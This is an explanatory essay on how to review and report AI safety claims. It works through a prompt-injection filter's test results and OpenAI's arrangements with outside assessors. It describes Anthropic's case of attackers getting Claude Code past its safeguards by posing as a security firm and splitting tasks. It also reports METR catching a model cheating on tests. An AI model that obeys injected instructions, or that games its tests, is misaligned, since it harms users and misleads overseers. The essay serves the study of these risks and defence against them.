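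Without the investigation, though, readers would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of how its agents reasoned and what they wrote to one another. Outsiders read the raw reasoning, noticed that records were missing and obtained most of them. They also published the terms of the investigation, so critics knew what to object to. A narrow scope can also be a reasonable way to start. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

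The critics are right that "independent" was not a fair description without a list of the terms, because OpenAI had too much control over the scope, the access and the text. The findings are still much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone would have been, at least on the seven questions. The investigation provides no evidence on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, but a reader who sees only the word "independent" could easily assume that somebody had checked them.

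### A rating by a company that sells protection

The makers of AI agents had no comparable control over the AI Risk Quadrant, a rating of 100 agents published in June 2026. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scores each agent on how easily an attacker could compromise it, how much damage would follow, and how good its defences are. The paper reports that 83% of claimed defences are "not publicly verifiable".

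According to the project's website, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, the scores come from public evidence, such as company documents and published research, not from attacks on the agents. The 83% figure therefore doesn't mean that 83% of defences failed a test.

A defence that counts as unverified under the scoring rules in Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* may still have been checked by an outsider. The rules give the top score of 3 only to defences with public evidence, such as published research or source code that anyone can inspect. A defence supported only by the vendor's own documentation can score at most 2. If a company paid a firm to attack its agent for six months but kept the report confidential, the defence would still count as unverified. Publishing the code would make the defence count as verifiable, even if nobody had read it.

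Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), a press release, says that 83% of vendors' security claims "cannot be independently verified". Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* says instead that 83% of claimed defences "lack independent verification", which changes the claim from unverifiable to unverified. Neelou told Help Net Security that by independent verification he meant evidence from public sources, but a reader who skipped that paragraph would probably think that 83% of the defences had never been tested by an outsider.

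Adversa AI's press release calls the rating independent. The company leads the project and sells attack testing and protection for AI agents. Its website lists Neelou and Malenkovich under its name, alongside contributors from other security companies and standards bodies. No agent maker appears to have commissioned the rating, so it does well on the questions about scope and text. But Adversa AI may gain customers if readers conclude that agents are badly defended. The press release is open about this. Help Net Security credits "independent researchers" and doesn't mention the company, so its readers had no reason to consider this motive.

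Adversa AI has published its method, though, so anyone can check it. The overall score is

*B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

where *A* is how exposed the agent is, *B* is how much damage it could do and *D* is the strength of its defences. When *D* is 7, the formula reduces to *B*. Suppose two agents are equally exposed and both have defences of 7, but one scores 8 for possible damage and the other 3. Their overall scores are 8 and 3. Adversa AI labels scores of 6 or more "minimal risk" and scores from 3 to 4 "high risk", so the agent that could do more damage gets the safer label. The company wants to reward powerful agents whose defences match their exposure, which is a defensible aim, but the label could badly mislead a buyer. This fault has nothing obvious to do with selling security products. A completely disinterested reviewer could have made the same mistake.

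### How much does the reviewer take on trust?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that every audit of a leading AI company should state how much confidence it can support. They define four AI Assurance Levels, and their cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
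| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, test logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | That their samples are typical and nobody is deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Anything they ask for, including the full models | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
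| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best anyone did at the time and recommend it as a minimum for leading developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

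The rules on independence get stricter too. At level 1, auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. At level 2, people must also wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and the auditor can't depend on one client for much of its income. At level 3, the money must come from someone other than the audited company.

The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit any of these levels, because it examined one incident rather than a company's system or practices. But the free computing it used was worth about as much as a level 1 audit would cost. A reviewer who refuses all help from the company has to find that money elsewhere.

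Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would get more work if companies followed the paper's advice. The paper lists its authors' employers, so readers can take this into account.

A small team doesn't have the resources for any of this, but it can copy the column on trust by listing what its reviewer accepted without checking. The developer's tester took her word that the 2,000 emails were harmless and that the filter he attacked was the one users would install. He could check the second claim in a few minutes by comparing his copy with the public download, and she should state in her report whether he did.

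### What companies count as outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, is more concerned with what an outside assessor does than with who pays. It describes three functions. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work by rerunning tests or examining the methods and reasoning. In robustness assessment, the assessor tests the same claim with methods it chooses, including attacks. In supplementation, the assessor adds skills or staff that the developer lacks.

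A volunteer who reruns the 1,000 texts through the filter is doing confirmation, and one who invents attacks is assessing robustness. If the developer asks a Spanish speaker to write 50 new attacks for her test, he is doing supplementation. His attacks would improve the test a lot, but she shouldn't later name him as an independent reviewer of it, because he would be judging his own work.

The Frontier Model Forum says that employees may do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team whose work they are testing. Brundage and colleagues don't accept a company's internal auditors as independent on their own. Their stricter view seems right for public claims. An employee may well be the best person to find a flaw, but can't easily publish it if the employer objects.

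The Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues also disagree about how much control developers should have over a review. The Forum describes developers as deciding when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, and it recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. They argue that a narrow scope lets a company technically keep its commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined. The Forum's members would be the ones examined, so they have reason to prefer less scrutiny, though they also have real secrets to protect.

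### Who could pay instead?

Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result. A firm that charges only when it finds a serious flaw breaks this rule, and so would one that charged only for a clean report. A fixed fee is better, but the auditor may still hope that a mild report will bring another contract. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when they say competition for clients led auditors to approve accounts too readily.

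They list several other possible sources of money:

- Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares mostly about losses that its policies cover, and a leaked mailbox may not be one of them.
- A regulator could collect money into a pool and pay auditors from it.
- An industry body could raise a levy on every company. If the companies run that body, they may still influence who gets the work.
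- Large customers could pay for audits of the products they rely on. They might want to keep the results to themselves.

There is little evidence about how well any of these work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one over the others. They call for research and want to see progress by the end of 2026.

Mozilla's payment for curl's audit shows that an outside sponsor can help a small project. Small teams could also pool their own money. If 40 teams that make tools for agents each paid $250 a year, the $10,000 would buy four 25-hour reviews at $100 an hour. An administrator would draw four teams at random, choose the reviewers and publish every result. Reviewers would have little reason to please the teams, because no team could hire or drop them.

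Each team would have only a 10% chance of being reviewed in any year, though, and the other 36 might still advertise their membership as if they had been reviewed. A team that knew its tool was weak could stay out, unless a marketplace or large customer required membership. Somebody would also have to oversee the administrator, who would choose the reviewers.

### What a small team can do for almost nothing

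Independence can conflict with skill. A randomly chosen person would probably pass all six tests but find nothing, while the people who know how to attack agents often work for companies that sell agents or protection for them. Brundage and colleagues face the same shortage of independent experts. As a compromise, they require that a lead auditor own no shares in the audited company but allow other team members to own some if they disclose it.

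The developer should make a similar trade openly. Suppose her tester works for a firm that sells a rival filter. She could add a disclosure statement to her report:

> I chose both reviewers, one because he has criticised filters like mine and the other because he has broken several. The second works for a company that sells a competing filter. I paid neither, and neither owes me a review or expects one. I suggested three weaknesses to look for but did not limit the attacks they could try on their own copies. They had all the code, and they used my test agent and my script for judging attacks. Both may publish their own accounts from 15 January without my approval. I asked one other person, who read the draft and declined to take part.

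A disclosure statement takes ten minutes to write. Its last sentence is the easiest to leave out, but it matters most when several people have declined or a reviewer has withdrawn after finding a problem. Disclosure doesn't remove bias. Readers learn that the tester works for a rival, but they have to guess whether that made him harsher or led him to keep his best attack for his employer. Because the developer decides what goes into the statement, the reviewers should read it before publication.

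If a team can't find volunteer reviewers and has to swap reviews, a ring of five teams is less likely than a pair to go easy on one another. Each team reviews the next in a randomly drawn order, and the last reviews the first, so no two teams review each other. But all five teams still benefit if every tool looks good, and teams that build similar filters may share the same blind spots. A team that competes directly with the one it reviews may also exaggerate a flaw, or copy a good idea before the other team has published it.

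The developer could ask the sceptic to name the reviewer. This takes one email, and readers can't then suspect her of picking someone lenient. He may name a friend who shares his opinions, or someone too busy to reply, so she should agree beforehand to accept the first person he suggests who has the time, and say so in her report.

Finally, she could let each reviewer describe the work in his own words, on a page she can't edit, and link to it from her report. He might write:

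> I spent three hours on version 0.3 and got two of about 30 attacks past it. I did not test attachments. I would not rely on it to protect a payroll account.

She would lose control over a sentence that could put off customers. He may also get something wrong, or never write the page at all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company should be able to correct factual errors before an audit appears and have its objections recorded where appropriate. She could likewise point out mistakes to him before he publishes, and answer anything she still disputes in her own report, next to the link.

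## What belongs in the technical report, and what in the summary?

The developer now has to turn the results from a benchmark, an automated attacker, two reviewers and a public challenge into a technical report, which might run to 15 pages, and an 80-word summary for her web page. Most people will read only the summary before they decide whether to install the filter. She needs the report even if only ten people read it, because nobody can check her claims from the summary alone. If one of those ten finds a mistake and says so publicly, everyone who relied on the summary benefits.

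### What the report should contain

For the filter, a complete report would contain:

- the claim and the threat model, with a result that would make her withdraw the claim
- the version and settings of the filter, the agent, its model and its tools in each test
- the attack sets, including any texts she dropped or changed, and what each attacker could spend in tries, hours and money
- how she scored each test, and how often the scoring is wrong
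- every result, including failures and tests she abandoned
- the limits, such as languages and attachments that nobody tested
- who reviewed which version, what they found, what she changed in response and what they still dispute
- the artefacts, or a note of what she is holding back
- a change log for corrections after publication

Versions cause trouble because the filter kept changing. The benchmark result belongs to version 0.3, the automated attacker faced version 0.4, and the public challenge used version 0.5. If she releases version 0.5 and quotes the best figure from each test, she will be describing a filter that never existed. She should rerun whatever she can afford on the version she releases. Suppose she does, and gets these results:

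| Test | Version 0.3 | Version 0.4 | Version 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack texts blocked, of 1,000 | 990 | Not run | 992 |
| Harmless emails blocked, of 2,000 | 40 | Not run | 62 |
| Ordinary tasks finished, of 200 (190 with no filter) | 180 | Not run | 174 |
| Tasks the automated attacker broke, of 20 (18 with no filter) | Not run | 11 | 9 |
| Successes in the public challenge | Not run | Not run | 0 |

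The drop from 11 broken tasks to 9 could easily be due to chance, so she can't claim that version 0.5 resists attackers better. The increase in false alarms is probably real, since she added rules between versions.

The last row depends on a script that decided whether each of the 2,400 attempts had succeeded. She can't check its successes by hand, because it recorded none. If she reads 100 random attempts and finds no success that the script missed, the rule of three implies that it could still have missed about 70 among the 2,400. A better check is to turn the filter off, collect 60 attacks that really did steal the file, and run the script on those. If it recognises all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of successes like them. The 60 should include some unusual ones, such as a file sent in pieces.

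She should also publish results for each task, because totals can hide useful evidence. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all results. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87% may not be any better. That is good advice, but overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference is due to chance.

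The intervals are roughly 32–77% for the 11 tasks broken with version 0.4 and 68–99% for the 18 broken without the filter, so they overlap. But if the 11 are all among the 18, seven tasks had a better outcome with the filter and none had a worse one. If the filter made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 128 chance of all seven favoring it. Readers can't work this out from the two totals alone.

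### What published guidance asks for

Several guides cover similar situations, but none covers this one exactly. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run automated tests of models. It is most useful on record-keeping. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and wants evaluators to keep full logs, record the exact version of the test code, and label practice runs so that nobody confuses them with the final one.

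It also recommends that evaluators adjust a test on one part of the data and report results only on another, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final run as a starting point. If the filter's benchmark is mostly reworded templates, the developer would have to split it by template, or near copies would end up in both parts. She has already written rules after reading some of the attacks, so she can no longer hold those back. Her report should disclose this next to the 992, and a few hundred new texts would give her a cleaner figure.

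The network leaves out red-teaming, testing agents and interpreting results, the areas where she most needs help. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) separates three kinds of claim: that a system can do something, that it does better than another system, and that its safeguards withstand attack. For a claim about safeguards, OpenAI wants the report to describe the behaviour or attack in question, the safeguards' settings, the attacker's strategy and tools, and the budget.

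OpenAI cites a UK test of hacking skills in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, and OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound. If the attacker broke nine tasks in its 100 tries, three of them during the last 20, the developer should likewise write "at least nine".

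OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success where the test allows repeated attempts. Suppose the attacker made 1,500 attempts across the 20 tasks, at two cents each, and broke nine tasks for $30. Excluding the cost of running the attacking model, that is about $3.30 per broken task, which would hardly deter someone who wants a confidential contract.

The playbook also lists ways a score can mislead. In one example, METR first estimated that a model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting flaws in the test, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours. OpenAI wants evaluators to report which successes they disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision. If the filter's developer and her tester disagree about whether a drafted email counts as a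 break, she can report both totals.

OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, and it warns that too large a budget can make a problem look worse than it is. But most of its advice on safeguards would make the tests harder to pass.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist of more than 20 questions for AI companies that report tests of their models' chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a bad test could in principle get full marks. Several of the questions still apply to a report on a filter. The report should include one test item and the response to it, state what result would prove its conclusion wrong, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

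McCaslin and colleagues also explain why naming a test isn't enough. OpenAI tested its model o3 on a public benchmark but changed the multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't follow such a change unless the company documents it well. The same applies if the developer drops 50 duplicates from her benchmark.

| Does the guide ask for this? | International Network | OpenAI | McCaslin and colleagues | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
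|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact system and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of tries and other costs | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| A check of automatic scoring by people | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A result that would refute the claim | No | No | Yes | No |
| Conflicts of interest | No | No | No | Yes |
| A defence's false alarms | No | No | No | No |

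The last row is a serious gap for anyone who sells or gives away a filter. These guides mainly cover what models can do, and tests of a model's knowledge don't involve harmless mail that a filter could wrongly block. A developer could follow all four guides and still publish a report on a filter that blocks so much harmless mail that the agent becomes useless.

Some companies share these details privately with government testers instead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives a good reason to publish them as well: pre-release testing is sometimes done under severe time pressure. A wider group of readers could suggest improvements that the testers had no time to consider.

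### Norms for the summary

Four norms are worth following when writing a summary, but published guidance directly supports only part of one. The other three come from common practice.

Researchers should release the summary with the report, not before it. A new tool gets most of its attention in the first few days. If the report comes out a month later, people will already have repeated the claim and installed the tool, and few will come back to check. But an urgent warning about a flaw shouldn't wait for the full report.

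Every number in the summary should also appear in the report. To check this before publishing, the developer can note beside each number the report page where it appears. If she can't find the page, she has to add the number to the report or cut it from the summary. The closest published advice is the network's recommendation to label versions so that people can trace a result to the test that produced it.

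The main limit should be in the same sentence as the main result. This norm has some support in guidance. OpenAI wants reports to pair headline scores with a discussion of what could distort them, and the French member of the international network advises evaluators to make limits clear in any reporting. Neither asks for both in one sentence, but people quote single sentences, and a limit in the next paragraph is easy to lose, as the number of attempts was in news reports about Gemini 4 Argon. A journalist can still leave out the limit when quoting the sentence, but is then responsible for the omission.

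Finally, the developer should correct the report and the summary together, because a correction that appears only in the report will reach almost nobody who saw the mistake. Suppose a reader shows that 12 of the 62 blocked emails counted as harmless weren't. The developer changes "62 of 2,000" to "50 of 1,988" in both texts on the same day, and records the old figure, the new one and the reason in the change log.

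Large companies sometimes correct their published conclusions as well as their numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic revised a risk report from February 2026. Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models, and it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The change is small, but a reader can see which omission caused it.

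The law requires some developers to publish summaries. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators, by the time they release a new model. In the EU, companies can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists the code as one of three frameworks that also require leading developers to write reports on the risks of using their own models internally. None of these requirements covers a small filter that runs alongside somebody else's model, although laws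 against misleading advertising might.

### Anthropic's post and its report on an espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The attackers had told Claude that it was helping a security firm test defences, and had split the work into tasks that looked innocent on their own. The public summary was a post, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It linked to a 13-page report to which Anthropic gave the same title. The two differ in several places:

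| Subject | Post | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the peak | First "thousands of requests per second", then "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" | "multiple operations per second" |
| Work done by the AI | 80–90% of the campaign | 80–90% of "tactical" work |
| Claude's mistakes | It "occasionally hallucinated credentials" | It "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" |
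| Decisions by people | Perhaps 4–6 critical ones per hacking campaign | The text describes the decisions but gives no total |

Anthropic corrected the speed on 14 November, the day after the post appeared. The first figure was probably hundreds of times too high. Anthropic handled the correction well, adding a dated note at the end of the post that quotes both the wrong wording and the right one. But anyone who read the post on the first day would have seen the correction only by returning to it. Someone checking each number in the post against the report before publication could have caught the error, and would also have questioned the "4–6".

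The first three differences make the AI look more capable in the post than in the report. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because writers tend to cut qualifying words such as "tactical" first when they shorten a text. The post does mention Claude's mistakes soon after the 80–90% figure.

The missing word matters because the percentage depends on what Anthropic counted. Anthropic bases the share on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but gives no formula. A program that sends several requests per second will easily account for most of them. The report also gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work in these examples.

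Neither measure includes building the software that directed Claude. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building it was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is a fairer short description than the post's "without substantial human intervention".

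Critics complained most about missing technical evidence. Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations can search their records for these indicators to find out whether the same group attacked them. Anthropic's report contains none, so the criticism is correct. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont told his readers that the report held nothing they could act on. *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that BleepingComputer, which published the article, asked for technical information and got no answer.

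Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, but did not want to share them with the general public. He gave no fuller reason. Anthropic may have worried that attackers would replace any servers they learned had been identified, or that the details might identify victims. Both concerns are reasonable, but Murray points out that US and allied government agencies had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese campaign. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations, so withholding the indicators from the public would mainly have harmed any victims it had failed to identify.

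Indicators would not have settled the larger doubt, though, because an address in a company's logs can show that the group was there but not whether Claude or a person chose the next step. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for more direct evidence, such as prompts, code samples and failures. She wanted to know how often people had intervened and which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well.

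Anthropic could have supported the 80–90% figure without publishing anything sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company give withheld details to an independent party and print that party's statement in the report. An outside investigator could have read a sample of the logs, counted the human decisions and confirmed or disputed the figure. Without such a check, readers have to trust a company that had something to gain, because it used the same post to advise security teams to try AI for defence. Semafor quoted Australian academics who warn that repetitive or vague disclosures can make customers sceptical, and noted that Anthropic's report had drawn some criticism for being vague.

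### Two summaries of the same filter

The developer can make her filter sound excellent without inventing any test results:

> This filter blocks 99% of prompt injections. In a two-week public challenge, 40 people tried 2,400 times to steal a private file from an AI agent protected by the filter, and failed every time. Two outside experts, one of them a well-known critic of such filters, examined it before release, and their comments led to eight improvements. It installs in a minute and slows email by less than a second, so you can finally let an assistant handle your inbox.

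A fair summary of the same length, 79 words, might read:

> Version 0.5 of the filter blocked 992 of 1,000 attack texts from one public list. An automated attacker with access to its rules still took over the test agent in 9 of 20 tasks, compared with 18 without the filter. The filter also wrongly blocked 62 of 2,000 harmless emails. None of the 40 people in a public challenge broke it. Two reviewers found ten flaws in version 0.3, two of which remain. The filter is not suitable as the only protection for private files.

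The misleading version opens with her original, uncheckable claim. The sentences about the challenge and the reviewers are accurate, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion from them. "Examined it before release" suggests that the experts saw the version on sale, but they saw version 0.3. "Eight improvements" leaves out the two flaws she didn't fix. Mentioning the critic makes it sound as if he now approves of the filter, which he may not. No test supports the advice at the end, which is the part most likely to lead to someone's email being stolen.

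The fair version will persuade fewer people to install the filter, and some of the people it puts off would have been safer with the filter than with nothing. It also has no room to mention that the filter caused the agent to fail 16 of 200 ordinary tasks. Readers who care about those failures can find them in the report, so the developer should link to it directly under the summary.

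## What may be withheld from readers, and who decides?

The developer's report lists what she is withholding. Her automated attacker produced texts that took over the test agent in nine of 20 tasks, and publishing them would make them available to everyone. She is also withholding the details of two flaws her reviewers found, because they are still in the filter. The 2,000 harmless emails are withheld because they came from a real office, where nobody agreed to have their mail published. But readers can't fully check her numbers without this material.

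### Good reasons to withhold, and a bad one

She has a good reason to withhold some of it, and in each case she can publish something in its place:

| Material | Reason to withhold it | What she can publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for exploiting a flaw she hasn't fixed | Attackers could use them before users have a fix | What the flaw puts at risk, and how to limit the damage |
| Attack texts that beat the filter | They may also work on other people's filters and agents | The kinds of attack, and how often each worked |
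| The office emails | They contain other people's private data | Counts by type, and a few invented examples |
| Code she plans to sell | Rivals could copy it | What the filter does, with the code open to reviewers |
| A few hundred new test texts | Makers could tune their filters to them | How she wrote them, a sample, and the results |

In every row she holds back details and still publishes the result. If she is tempted to withhold the result too, she should ask whether she would have withheld the same material had the test gone well. She would keep the office emails private whether the filter blocked two of them or 200. If the attacker had broken 0 of 20, she would not have called that count confidential, so she should also publish it when it is 9 of 20. She should not withhold a finding because it is unwelcome, since unwelcome findings are often the ones users most need.

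A developer may keep her code secret because she wants to sell it, but by Kerckhoffs's principle she shouldn't tell users that the secrecy protects them.

Stating a limit honestly sometimes shows attackers what to exploit. Suppose one of the two remaining flaws is that the filter ignores attachments. If she says so, attackers will know to put their instructions in attachments. She should still disclose it, because an attacker with a copy of the filter would find the flaw in minutes, while an office administrator probably never would. She would have a better case for silence if the flaw had taken an expert a week to find and she expected to fix it within days.

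Most of these reasons are also temporary. She can publish the exploit once users have had time to install a fix, and she can release a test's texts when she retires the test, but the office emails stay private. Her note should give a release date wherever she can set one.

### The Canadian case for openness

In a post published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes as a general rule that evaluators be as open as they can and withhold material only by deliberate choice. The institute argues that without clear reporting, nobody can trust results, compare them or use them to make decisions. It adds that openness helps other researchers find mistakes in the test. UK AISI summarises the post as a case for maximum transparency, balanced by selective disclosure.

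The institute would withhold three kinds of material: datasets with dangerous contents, such as instructions for making weapons; attack methods that would help malicious users; and test sets that later models might train on. An evaluator who can't release a dataset should explain how it was made and validated, perhaps with synthetic examples.

The institute also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The system's owner may need every detail to repair it. For the filter, this would mean publishing the kinds of attack and sending the exact texts to any company whose product is also vulnerable to them. A government institute may not have time for a small filter, so the developer might have to use a university researcher as the trusted party.

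The institute thinks that holding back part of a test set substantially reduces the risk only if the part is large, because a company can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. It says evaluators are still debating how large it should be. The hidden part can also expose cheating or accidental training on the test. Suppose the developer writes 400 new attack texts, publishes a random 200 and keeps the rest hidden. A year later, a rival's filter blocks 198 of the published texts but only 180 of the hidden ones. Chance would very rarely produce so large a gap, so the rival's filter has probably been tuned to the published texts.

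She would have to run that test on her own computer, or the rival would see the hidden texts. This is harder with a large company's model, because the company won't hand over the model and the evaluator doesn't want to hand over the test. *Position* (2025) calls this the problem of mutual privacy and explores cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both sides. A filter that anyone can download avoids most of the difficulty. The developer's tester can even keep his best attacks secret and report only how many worked, although she then can't fix the weaknesses they exploited.

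The institute goes too far in advising evaluators to withhold from public reports every feature of a test that could help malicious people. Read literally, this advice would stop the developer from saying that her filter ignores attachments. The institute's other advice, that disclosure should be proportionate to the system's risks and likely impact, suits her better.

The institute writes as though the evaluator decides what to withhold. When outsiders review a large AI company, the company usually has a say as well.

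### What OpenAI let its reviewers publish

In June 2026 METR published a short evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which opened with a note on independence. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to check for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

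OpenAI approved some unflattering findings, including METR's report that it had caught the model cheating on tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. This suggests that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding, at least on that point. The agreement would still have allowed OpenAI to depart from that understanding if the findings had been worse.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a pilot review of its AI monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They were always escorted and had to use OpenAI's devices. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information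 from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. They told readers about this restriction and said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

In November OpenAI announced longer assessments by four outside organisations whose staff would work inside the company. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, agreed to send six people for four months. Under the publication terms quoted by the writer Zvi, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls its right to explain these limits an essential part of the deal in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

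Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI tests its models for faults such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab takes no payment and controls its own report, except that OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information and the lab can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

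| Review | What reviewers can see | What OpenAI can keep from the public | What reviewers can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning and written answers from OpenAI | Anything that depends on non-public information, including conclusions | METR described the terms and said that no conclusion had changed |
| METR and Redwood pilot | Internal code, documents and some staff | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | That OpenAI had the right to redact, but not what it redacted |
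| Apollo Research | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce | A handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

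Reviewers in the summer pilot saw a lot but could tell the public very little about it. Apollo's publication terms are clearly better for readers, although OpenAI could still label an embarrassing document confidential. Readers would then have to rely on Apollo to say that the redaction had weakened its evidence.

The other two assessors also have narrow tasks. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

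### Access that falls short of a promise

A company doesn't have to redact a document its reviewers never saw. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need access equivalent to an employee's, because some of the worst risks arise long before a model is released. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted much less access than that.

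UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it looks bad. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

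Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a sensible compromise, because an employee may be mistaken and readers still learn that a gap exists. But an employee with bad news may say nothing if the company will know about the conversation.

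Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

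Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected. According to Zvi, all three had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they say the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week Balesni left OpenAI. Balesni asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer. The three may have a grievance over losing their jobs, but they also know from experience what an outside reviewer is likely to miss.

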